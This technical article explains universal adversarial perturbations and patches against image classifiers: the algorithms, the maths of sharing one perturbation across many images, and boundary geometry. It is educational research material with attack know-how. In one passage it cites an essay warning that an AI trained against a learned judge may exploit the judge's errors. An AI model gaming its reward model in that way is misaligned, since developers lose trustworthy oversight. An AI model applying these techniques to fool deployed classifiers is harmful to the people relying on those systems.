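# Universal adversarial perturbations and patches: what happens to an exploit that must work on many inputs

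## What universal perturbations and patches are

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to almost any photograph, changes the label an image classifier gives it. An adversarial patch is a visible region, such as a printed sticker, that has a similar effect when it covers part of a scene. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presented patches that anyone could print and lay on a table.

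Universal perturbations and patches are types of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Most adversarial examples use an alteration calculated for a single input, which only has to work on that input, but a universal perturbation or patch has to work unchanged on images its maker has never seen.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

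An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers, with three brightness values per pixel for a colour image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that is 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label through a series of simple arithmetic steps, and it predicts the label with the highest probability. The constants in those steps, usually millions of them, are the network's weights.

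The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on one image, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the image and $y$ is the correct label. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. A computer can calculate how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight or pixel value, and a gradient is a list of those responses. The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, shows which way to nudge each weight to raise or lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, does the same for each pixel value, with the weights held fixed.

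Training follows the gradient on the weights. It looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss over a whole dataset as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

An attack follows the gradient on the input to increase the loss. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that this is the same procedure that trained the model, so "if you can train your model, you can attack your model." However, training averages over many examples while the usual attack uses only one image, and this difference matters a good deal for universal perturbations.

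### An attack on one image

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added to the image the perturbation

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

which moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Changes too small to see can matter because there are so many of them. Take a classifier that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and let $m$ be the average size of a weight. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$. That grows with the number of pixels, while the change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size has no effect on average, since its pushes in the two directions cancel.

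A stronger attack repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, now a standard method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\alpha$ is the length of a step. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection: if a step has carried the image outside the allowed set, the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed point. (The loss goes up, despite the name. The method descends on the negative of the loss.)

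The allowed set usually comes from a bound on the perturbation's size, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so bounding it limits every pixel to a small change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 bound lets the attacker put most of the change into one corner of the picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set their bounds at 10 for L-infinity and 2,000 for L2. Their images have average norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each bound is roughly 4 percent of the corresponding average. An L2 norm of 2,000 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each value by about 5, which a person will hardly notice.

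Carlini illustrates a per-image attack with a photograph that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After the perturbation, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Such an exploit is extreme in three ways: the perturbation is tiny for its effect, the method works almost every time, and nothing in the perturbation looks like guacamole.

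An attacker who needs to fool a model on only one image also has many perturbations to choose from. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search for a perturbation from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the perturbations had little in common. The distances between them were close to those between random points, and the angles were near 90 degrees. So one image seems to have a great many unrelated perturbations that do about equal damage. The attacker loses most of that freedom when the same change must work on many inputs, a requirement that can be called the shared constraint.

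### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of natural images and $\hat{k}(x)$ the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

1. $\|v\|_p \le \xi$
2. $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1 - \delta$

The first condition limits the perturbation's size, where $p$ sets the norm and $\xi$ is the largest size allowed. The second requires that a randomly drawn image's label change with probability at least $1-\delta$, so $\delta$ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. Researchers estimate this probability on a set of test images and call the result the fooling rate. It compares the new label with the classifier's original label, so an image that was already misclassified counts as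 fooled if its label changes at all, even to the correct one.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) remark in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural cutoff for how high the success rate must be before a perturbation counts as universal. The word "universal" means that the perturbation works across many images, not necessarily across other classifiers. Success on a model other than the one used to compute the attack is called transfer and must be measured separately.

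Universal perturbations give an attacker a large practical advantage over per-image attacks. Once the perturbation has been computed, the attacker only has to add it to each new image. A per-image attack requires having the image in advance and running a new optimisation, with access to the model, for each one.

The price of that convenience shows up when one writes the two problems side by side. The per-image attacker chooses a new perturbation inside the average, and the universal attacker chooses once, outside it:

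$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is its size bound. The right-hand side is the quantity that Mądry and colleagues train networks to keep small. The left-hand side cannot exceed it, because a per-image attacker could use the shared perturbation on every image. The same argument holds for the fooling rate. So for any classifier and size bound, the best shared perturbation does no better than the best individual ones, but the inequality does not determine the size of the gap.

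### Patches

Brown and colleagues allowed the change to be visible. Their patch replaces the pixels beneath it with whatever values work best, but it can cover only a limited part of the image. To make one, they pasted a candidate patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the target label, which was "toaster" in their best-known example. Because they averaged over photographs as well as placements, the patch's effect cannot depend on any particular background.

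To perturb every pixel, an attacker must control the digital image after the camera has taken it. A patch only has to be placed in front of the camera, so physical trials mostly use patches. A sticker that covers a tenth of the frame and a pattern that changes every pixel value by 10 are both "small" in some sense, but there is no common scale for comparing their sizes.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

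An untargeted attack succeeds when it makes the classifier return any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns the label the attacker chose beforehand. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), makes much the same distinction. The usual score for untargeted attacks is the fooling rate. For targeted attacks, it is the targeted success rate, the share of images that the classifier assigns to the chosen label.

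Untargeted and targeted success rates can differ widely. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this work, has 1,000 labels in its standard version. An untargeted attack on an image succeeds if the model gives any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. A fooling rate from one paper is therefore not comparable to a targeted success rate from another.

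The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is slightly blurred for universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose no target, but their perturbations still sent most images to a few dominant labels. Park and colleagues, who studied only targeted perturbations, take this as a hint that untargeted ones may have similar properties.

The distinction matters when comparing the size of a patch with the size of a single-image perturbation. Brown and colleagues note that their patches must be much larger than the change needed to fool a classifier on a single image. They cite earlier work in which altering one pixel in a 32 by 32 picture, about 0.1 percent of the image, was enough to fool a classifier on most images. But the one-pixel attack was untargeted and fitted to the same model it was meant to fool. The patch in the comparison was targeted, had to work at any position,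 and was tested on a model not used in fitting it. Some of the difference in size must come from these other demands, so the comparison doesn't show how much comes from having to work on many images.

### Degrees of sharing

Per-image attacks, universal perturbations, patches and ordinary training all use gradient steps to adjust a set of numbers. They differ in how many inputs a single setting of those numbers must work on.

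| What the gradient steps adjust | What one setting must work on | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| A perturbation | One image | Per-image attack |
| A perturbation | $K$ images | Perturbation fitted to a small base set |
| A perturbation | Nearly all natural images | Universal perturbation |
| A patch | Nearly all images, in many positions and lightings | Adversarial patch |
| The weights of a network | Every example in a training set | Training |

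The base set is the set of images used to compute a universal perturbation, and $K$ is the number of images in it. Park and colleagues studied the upper part of this table experimentally by raising $K$ from 1, which is a per-image attack, to 256. This tests the effect of sharing one perturbation across images more cleanly than comparing patches with one-pixel attacks, because the classifier, the type of attack and the size bound stay the same.

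The lower rows also differ in other ways, since a patch is not subject to the bound on pixel changes and weights are a different kind of variable from pixels. The inequality above covers only the rows that adjust a perturbation under one common size bound, so any conclusion about the last row needs further argument.

### Larger, less reliable, more recognisable

The suspicion that sharing weakens exploits can be split into three measurable claims. The first is that shared exploits are larger, meaning that the size bound needed to reach a given success rate rises with the number of images. The second is that they are less reliable, meaning that the success rate at a given size bound falls as the number of images grows. Both claims describe the same curve of success against size, so a study that establishes one has largely established the other. The inequality also implies the direction of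 both effects, at least for the best possible attacks, and experiments can measure how strong the effects are.

The third claim is that shared exploits are more recognisable, meaning that a person can see something of the label an exploit produces by looking at the magnified pattern. Park and colleagues report that their perturbations fitted to one image looked like noise even when magnified, while their universal ones contained regions that resembled birds or the heads of cats.

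No inequality guarantees that a perturbation shared across many images will be recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The sign of its gradient depends only on the image's label, so a single pattern is the best attack on every 3, and its negative is the best attack on every 7. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this attack raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The pattern was no larger or less reliable than one made for a single image, yet they judged that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. If sharing makes exploits recognisable in deep networks, the reason must be something about those networks and the images they learn from.

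Exploits are also a concern during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers a main AI system that developers train to score well with a second model, which has learned to stand in for a human judge. Training then rewards the main system for exploiting any error in the judge that raises its score. The essay points out that learned judges of language models still give high scores to gibberish, and that developers need an extra penalty during training to limit this. Its table of risks, which it labels subjective, rates the risk of exploitation as "high" for this kind of training and "low-medium" for training by imitation.

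Much of the reason to expect such errors to be plentiful and easy to find comes from per-image attacks. Carlini defends studying attackers because they give an estimate of the true worst case, so if a determined adversary cannot cause a failure, chance will not cause it either. An adversary's success is much weaker evidence that chance would cause the same failure, because the adversary can tailor a perturbation to one photograph, while training must find one set of weights for a whole dataset. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, 2019) similarly argues that the per-image setting heavily favours the adversary, and that poor results there need not mean robustness is out of reach elsewhere.

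Whether the gap between the two settings is reassuring depends partly on who oversees the training. According to the FAR AI essay, a judge that keeps training alongside the main system should be able to recover from an exploit fairly easily, as long as the exploit doesn't fool the people who supply the corrections, but recovery is less likely if the exploit is subtle or rare.

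## How one perturbation is fitted to many images

An attack on a single image follows the gradient at that image. A universal perturbation is fitted to a base set of images, each with a different gradient, so the attacker must combine these gradients into one pattern. The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues goes through the images one at a time and corrects the pattern at each one. Park and colleagues instead average the gradients before every step, and Brown and colleagues also average over the positions, sizes and angles of a patch.

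### One image at a time

The 2016 algorithm relies on the classifier's decision boundary, the set of points at which the predicted label switches from one to another. To change an image's label, the perturbation must push the image across that boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation $v$ as follows:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ in the base set and add $v$ to it. If its label has already changed, go on to the next image.
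3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra step that carries the image to the boundary: $$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \ne \hat{k}(x_i).$$
4. Add this step to $v$. If the result exceeds the size bound, project it back to the nearest allowed perturbation.
5. After a pass through the whole base set, measure the fooling rate on it. Stop if the rate has reached the target $1-\delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

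For an L-infinity bound of 10, the projection cuts any pixel change above 10 back to 10. For an L2 bound, it shrinks every pixel change by the same factor.

Step 3 is a per-image attack, which the algorithm runs with DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the nearby boundary as flat and steps towards it. The result is universal because each attack starts from $x_i + v$, the image with all previous corrections added, and because the algorithm skips images that $v$ already fools. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried a cruder method on the classifier CaffeNet, computing a separate perturbation for every clean image and adding them all up. At an L2 norm of 2,000, the sum fooled far fewer images than their algorithm's perturbation, which fooled 85 percent.

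A correction for one image can undo the correction for another. If one step raises a pixel value by 6 and the next lowers it by 6, the pixel returns to its original value, and the first image may get its original label back. The repeated passes are meant to repair such damage, but they may not succeed. As written, the algorithm stops only when it reaches the target fooling rate, so it would run forever if the size bound were too tight to reach that rate.

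The algorithm accepts the first universal perturbation that meets the target, rather than searching for the smallest or most effective one. Which perturbation it finds depends on the order of the images. Five shufflings of the base set gave five patterns, and the normalised inner product between any two was at most 0.1, where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as a sign that universal perturbations are diverse. Park and colleagues doubt this because repeated runs of their own method gave patterns that looked much alike. They also question whether an inner product between pixels is the right measure of similarity.

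### Averaging the gradients

Park and colleagues pose the problem as one of minimising an average loss towards a target label $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, t)\right].$$

They replace the expectation with an average over a base set of $K$ images and solve the problem by mini-batch projected gradient descent. Each step draws a batch $B$ from the base set, computes every image's gradient with the current perturbation already added, and moves against the average:

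$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i + \delta, t), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi(\delta - \alpha g).$$

Fitting the perturbation uses the ordinary training loop, but updates the perturbation instead of the model's weights. Park and colleagues used batches of 128 or 256 images and made up to 100 passes over the base set, though about five passes were enough when the base set was the entire training set. The exact settings made little difference as long as the first steps were neither too small nor too large.

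This example uses invented numbers to show how averaging over images affects one update. There are three images, A, B and C, with four pixels each. Each entry below is the rate at which the log-probability of the target label rises as that pixel gets brighter. This is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | +6 | −5 | +1 | +2 |
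| Image B | −4 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Image C | −2 | +6 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The largest entries are all in the first two pixels, and they cancel completely across the three images. Brightening pixel 1 helps a lot on image A but does equal harm on B and C combined. Pixel 3 has a weak effect on each image, but none of it cancels because the effect is the same on all three. Pixel 4 cancels only partly because it helps on two images by more than it hurts on the third.

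If the attacker fitted a perturbation to image A alone, a step of length 1 along A's row would raise the target's log-probability on A by about 8.1, the length of that row. The same step would lower it by 1.5 on image B and 5.5 on image C. A step of length 1 along the average row raises it by 2.1 on A and 2.8 on B, and lowers it by 0.7 on C. No other step of that length gives a higher average gain, at least while the step is small enough for the gradients to stay accurate. This example illustrates the first two claims about sharing. The shared exploit must be larger, because A now needs a step nearly four times as long for the same gain, and it is less reliable, because it lowers the target's log-probability on C.

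The next update uses new gradients. With this loss, an image's gradient shrinks as its target probability approaches 1, so images that already give the target label have little further influence, and images like C, on which the attack is failing, count for more. The 2016 algorithm does something similar, but more crudely, by skipping images that are already fooled.

For larger batches, one can write each image's gradient as $g_i = c + r_i$, where $c$ is the part common to all images and $r_i$ is the part peculiar to image $i$. The average is then

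$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i = c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i.$$

If the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. With 256 images, the average is a sixteenth as long as a single peculiar part, while $c$ keeps its full length. An exploit fitted by averaging must therefore rely mainly on $c$, and it works only if $c$ is not close to zero.

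### Between one image and all of them

Mummadi describes the same conflict as a "competition" between images for a perturbation of limited capacity, and varies how many images compete by splitting a batch into heaps of $s$ images and fitting one perturbation to each heap. With $s = 1$ this is a per-image attack. The highest average loss that the attacker can reach never increases when $s$ doubles, by the same argument that shows universal attacks cannot beat per-image ones. A perturbation fitted with a small $s$ need not work on any new image, since it may fit only the few images in its heap.

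Fitting one perturbation to two images does more than split its size budget between them. It also weakens the patterns that help to identify the target class. Park and colleagues tested this on a ten-label version of ImageNet. They perturbed photographs towards randomly chosen labels, trained a new classifier on the results with those labels, and then measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. High accuracy meant that the perturbations contained patterns that help to identify the target class. Accuracy was 76.6 percent with perturbations fitted to single images under an L2 bound of 3.0, but only 57.1 percent with perturbations fitted to pairs under a bound of 6.0. The larger bound does not explain the drop, because single-image perturbations at 6.0 gave 74.5 percent.

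The budget account predicts similar results for the first two cases, so fitting to even two images seems to change the kind of pattern the search finds. Cancellation would have this effect. In the example above, the average lacks the entries that mattered most to each image, so it is not a weaker copy of any one image's gradient.

### Losses that the procedure adds

Some of the damage from combining images comes from the way the attacker combines them. Under an L-infinity bound, attackers commonly take sign steps, which ignore how large each entry of the gradient is. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give an example with two successive batches whose gradients are

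$$(-0.01,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0.70) \quad \text{and} \quad (1.00,\ 0.02,\ 0.30,\ -0.01).$$

The sum of these gradients is largest at the first and last pixels, at 0.99 and 0.69. But two sign steps move each of those pixels once up and once down, back to where it started, so a gradient of −0.01 cancels one of 1.00. The two middle pixels move twice in the same direction.

Larger batches reduce this problem because their average gradients vary less from step to step, but Liu and colleagues found that beyond a certain size they make the perturbation work less well on new images. They instead explore with many small batches, add up the raw gradients and take the sign once at the end. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) lists results for both approaches with the same 500 photographs. On the network ResNet-152, ordinary sign steps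 reached a fooling rate of 23 percent and aggregated gradients reached 52 percent. A low fooling rate can therefore result from a poor search as well as from the requirement that one perturbation work on many images, and early results probably understate what the best shared perturbation could do.

Untargeted attacks have another difficulty, which Mummadi calls a winner-takes-all tendency. They maximise the loss on the correct label, and that loss has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 20 on one image and 0.01 on another, while a second perturbation makes the model misclassify both images with a loss of 3 on each. The first has a higher average loss, about 10 against 3, even though the model misclassifies only one of the images.

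The usual solution is to cap each image's loss. Mummadi sets the cap at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the correct label's probability below 20 percent. The average losses then become 0.8 and 1.6, and the perturbation that fools both images has the higher average. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) independently proposed a capped loss with mini-batch steps, and reported that the combination produced universal perturbations much faster than earlier methods.

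### Averaging over positions and angles

A patch has to cope with changes in its own appearance as well as changes in the scene. The technique for this comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted a single object to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They called it expectation over transformation. Let $T$ be a distribution of transformations, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise. In place of the target's log-probability on one fixed image, the attacker maximises its average over $T$:

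$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\left[\log P(t \mid \tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\right].$$

Here $x$ is the original image or surface pattern, $x'$ is the altered one and $t$ is the target label. The second term penalises visible change. In it, $d$ is a distance between colours that roughly matches human perception, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each step draws a fresh sample of transformations and averages their gradients. Each gradient has to be traced back through the transformation to the pattern the attacker controls. This is straightforward for a three-dimensional object in a fixed pose, because every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at a time and, because rendering was slow, reused up to 80 percent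 of them from one step to the next.

Brown and colleagues added the scene to the average. They define an operator $A(p, x, l, \tau)$ that takes a patch $p$, applies the transformation $\tau$ to it and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. The patch is then the solution of

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, \tau \sim T,\, l \sim L}\left[\log P(t \mid A(p, x, l, \tau))\right],$$

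where $X$ is a set of photographs and $L$ a distribution over locations. Each update traces the gradients from a batch of pasted photographs back to the patch and moves it along their average. There is no penalty for visible change. If the attacker wants a disguise, a further constraint can keep the patch close to a chosen starting picture.

The cancellation in the three-image example also applies to placements. Suppose that brightening one point of the patch helps when the patch sits at an even-numbered pixel and hurts equally when it sits one pixel to the right. Over random placements the two effects average to zero, so brightening that point gives no net benefit. Detail that depends on exact alignment drops out, leaving only features that work wherever the patch lands. For their strongest patches, Brown and colleagues also trained on five classifiers at once, which should similarly remove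 features that work on only one network.

A perturbation must be larger to survive more kinds of variation. Athalye and colleagues report that an example robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling. No perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. They also distinguish this kind of robustness, which applies to one object in many views, from universality over images. In their preliminary experiments, universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformation, so an attacker who needs both properties has to average over both images and transformations.

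### Few images or none

All the procedures so far use a base set, often a large one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually took 10,000 photographs, ten for each ImageNet label. Khrulkov and Oseledets (*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, 2017) needed only 64, and they used neither labels nor a loss. They looked for the perturbation that would most disturb a hidden layer, one of the network's stages between the pixels and the label.

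For a small perturbation $v$, the change in a hidden layer's output is approximately $J(x)v$. The matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output of the layer responds to each pixel of image $x$. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore look for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|v\|_p = \xi} \; \sum_{j} \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q,$$

where $q$ sets the norm that measures the disturbance. The solution is a singular vector of the Jacobians stacked on top of one another, meaning the direction that the combined matrix stretches most. They find it by the power method: multiply a trial vector by the stacked matrix, multiply the result by the transposed matrix, rescale, and repeat until the vector settles. (Other norms need an extra adjustment after each multiplication.) The matrix for one layer and 64 images would fill about 30 terabytes, so they compute the products without ever storing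 it.

Every term in this sum is positive or zero because it measures the size of the disturbance, regardless of direction, so images cannot cancel one another as they do in an average of gradients. The images must still share one perturbation of limited size, but they need only be sensitive along the same line. That may help explain why a few images are enough. On VGG-19, 16 photographs gave a fooling rate of 56 percent, and larger batches did not improve it much.

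Other methods use no photographs at all, and Chaubey and colleagues call these data-independent. An early one, Fast Feature Fool, looks for a perturbation that produces the largest possible activations at every layer. A recent example is IntriUAP, by Yan and Tian. It applies to networks whose nonlinear stages never increase the distance between two inputs, so that only the linear stages can amplify a perturbation. The method has four steps:

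1. For each linear layer, compute the input direction that the layer stretches most.
2. Pass the current perturbation through the linear layers and record its form on entering each one.
3. Adjust the perturbation by gradient steps so that these recorded forms line up with the directions from step 1.
4. Clip every pixel change to the size bound, and repeat from step 2.

In the theory behind this procedure, Yan and Tian prove only an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a perturbation. There may be no single perturbation that reaches this limit, because the output of one layer may not line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. They also say that the fooling rate falls by only 4 percent when the attacker can see just half of the linear layers. Their figures support this for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 the rate falls from 93 to 67 percent.

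Still, when a perturbation computed without photographs fools most photographs, much of its success must come from the network's weights. The images in a base set then mainly help locate directions to which the network is already sensitive. This is truer of some networks than others. IntriUAP comes within a few points of the best image-based methods on AlexNet and the VGG networks, but it trails the method of Liu and colleagues by about 30 points on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

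The term "data-free" also needs qualification, because the weights come from training on ImageNet photographs and carry information about them. IntriUAP gets its best results on VGG-16 and ResNet-152 when it starts from ImageNet's average colour, and starting from random noise gives lower fooling rates on those networks. Both IntriUAP and the singular-vector method are untargeted, so their success does not show that an attacker could force a chosen label with little or no data.

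## Theory: why one direction can fool many images

One perturbation can fool a classifier on many images only if those images share a weakness. Per-image attacks would be possible even if the decision boundaries were wrinkled and faced in all directions. According to the introductory essay *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, universal attacks mean that the boundaries near natural images face in correlated directions. A simple linear model shows how much correlation an attacker needs.

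### The price of sharing in a linear model

Suppose an attacker wants to fool $n$ images with one perturbation $v$. Each image has a gradient $g_i$ of length 1, and its label changes once $v$ pushes it a distance of 1 along that gradient, so the attacker needs $g_i \cdot v \ge 1$ for every $i$. For a single image, the shortest solution is $v = g_i$, with length 1. Suppose also that the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is the same number, $c$. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if they partly oppose each other.

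Let $s$ be the sum of all the gradients. Adding up the $n$ requirements gives $s \cdot v \ge n$, and $s \cdot v$ can never exceed $\|s\|\,\|v\|$. The cosines determine the length of $s$:

$$\|s\|^2 = n + n(n-1)c = n\left(1+(n-1)c\right).$$

Therefore

$$\|v\| \ge \frac{n}{\|s\|} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}.$$

The perturbation $v = s/(1+(n-1)c)$ has this length and pushes every image by exactly 1, so no shorter one exists. Since a per-image attack has length 1, the formula also gives how many times longer a shared perturbation must be.

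| Number of images | $c=0$ | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| No limit | grows without end | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

When the gradients are perpendicular, the length of the perturbation must grow as the square root of the number of images. If the gradients agree even slightly, it never needs to be more than $1/\sqrt{c}$ times as long as a per-image perturbation, because all the gradients share a common part of length $\sqrt{c}$. With $c = 0.1$, this part is about a third as long as the whole gradient. A perturbation along the common part alone must therefore be about three times as long as a per-image one, and it then works on any number of images.

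If the perturbation's length can be at most 3, the best one fools 9 images out of 100 when $c = 0$ and 81 when $c = 0.1$. Agreement matters even more for images outside the base set. Suppose a new image's gradient has cosine $c$ with each of the others. The shortest perturbation that fools all $n = 100$ base images pushes the new image by $nc/(1+(n-1)c)$. That is 0.92 when $c = 0.1$, so making the perturbation 9 percent longer would fool the new image as well. When $c = 0$ the push is zero, so the perturbation has no effect on the new image even though it fools the whole base set.

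When the cosine $c$ between each pair of gradients is negative, a shared perturbation must be more than $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one for a single image. For 100 images with $c = -0.005$, it must be about 14 times as long, compared with 10 times at $c = 0$. At $c = -1/99$, the lowest value that 100 equal cosines can have, the gradients add up to zero and no shared perturbation of any length exists. With two images, this happens when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

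A perturbation that fools many images may need to be barely larger than one made for a single image, or it may not exist, depending on how closely the directions that fool each image align. We cannot tell from the model how closely they align in a real network. The model also omits an important effect by treating each gradient as fixed, since in a deep network the gradient changes as the image is perturbed.

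### How far the boundaries agree on CaffeNet

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how similar the direction of the decision boundary is near different images, using the classifier CaffeNet. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, or normal to it, so it gives the direction the boundary faces near that image. They scaled every normal to length 1 and made the normals the columns of a matrix.

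The singular values of such a matrix measure how strongly the columns concentrate along a few directions. A linear classifier with two labels has one flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel and only one singular value is nonzero. Singular values decline slowly when the columns are random, but CaffeNet's declined quickly, which suggests that most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

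Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, scaled it to an L2 norm of 2,000 and added it to images not used to find those singular vectors. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for a random vector of the same norm drawn from the whole space.

The difference arises because a random vector spreads its length over all the dimensions of its space. In a space of $m$ dimensions, its component along any given direction is typically its length divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For a vector of length 2,000, that component is about 200 in a space of 100 dimensions, but only about 5 in the roughly 150,000 dimensions of the whole image. The estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool most images implies that a typical image is about 50 from its boundary, so a component of 200 is usually enough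 if it points toward the boundary.

That proviso probably explains much of the failure on the other 62 percent. If an image has a single flat boundary nearby, reversing a vector that pushes the image towards the boundary makes it push the image away. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so on average it can fool at most half of such images. The 2016 algorithm fools 85 percent with a vector of the same length because it chooses the direction. But the flat picture does not by itself explain how one direction can push most images towards their boundaries.

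### Flat boundaries

A year later, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this picture into two theorems, one for boundaries that are roughly flat near each image and one for boundaries that curve. To keep the formulas simple, both theorems assume that every image is the same distance from its boundary and use that distance as the unit of length.

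The flat theorem has two assumptions. The normals must lie almost entirely in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, with a projection onto it of length at least $1-\xi$. And the flat description must be accurate in the following sense: whenever a perturbation $v$ is long enough along an image's normal to cross the flat boundary, either $x+v$ or $x-v$ has a new label. There is then a vector of length at most

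$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta(1-\xi)}$$

such that, for a share of at least $1-\delta$ of images, adding it or subtracting it changes the label. (Here $e$ is the constant 2.718.) The proof draws $v$ at random from the subspace, just as in the CaffeNet test. For each image, the random vector reaches far enough along the normal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The average share of images fooled is therefore at least $1-\delta$, and some particular vector must do at least as well as the average.

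In the linear model with perpendicular gradients, a perturbation that fools $n$ images must be $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one that fools a single image. The flat theorem replaces $n$ with the number of dimensions that the images' normals span, so the required size stops growing once the normals of the base set span the whole subspace. For a linear classifier with $L$ labels, the normals span only $L-1$ dimensions.

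The theorem allows the vector to be added to some images and subtracted from others. This weakens the result considerably, because an attacker who must use one fixed vector cannot choose the sign for each image. For example, in the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, the two digits need opposite signs, so a fixed vector fools only about half of a balanced set. In general, the theorem guarantees that either $v$ or $-v$ fools a share of at least $(1-\delta)/2$. It proves that a universal direction exists, which is a weaker result than the existence of a universal perturbation as most papers define it.

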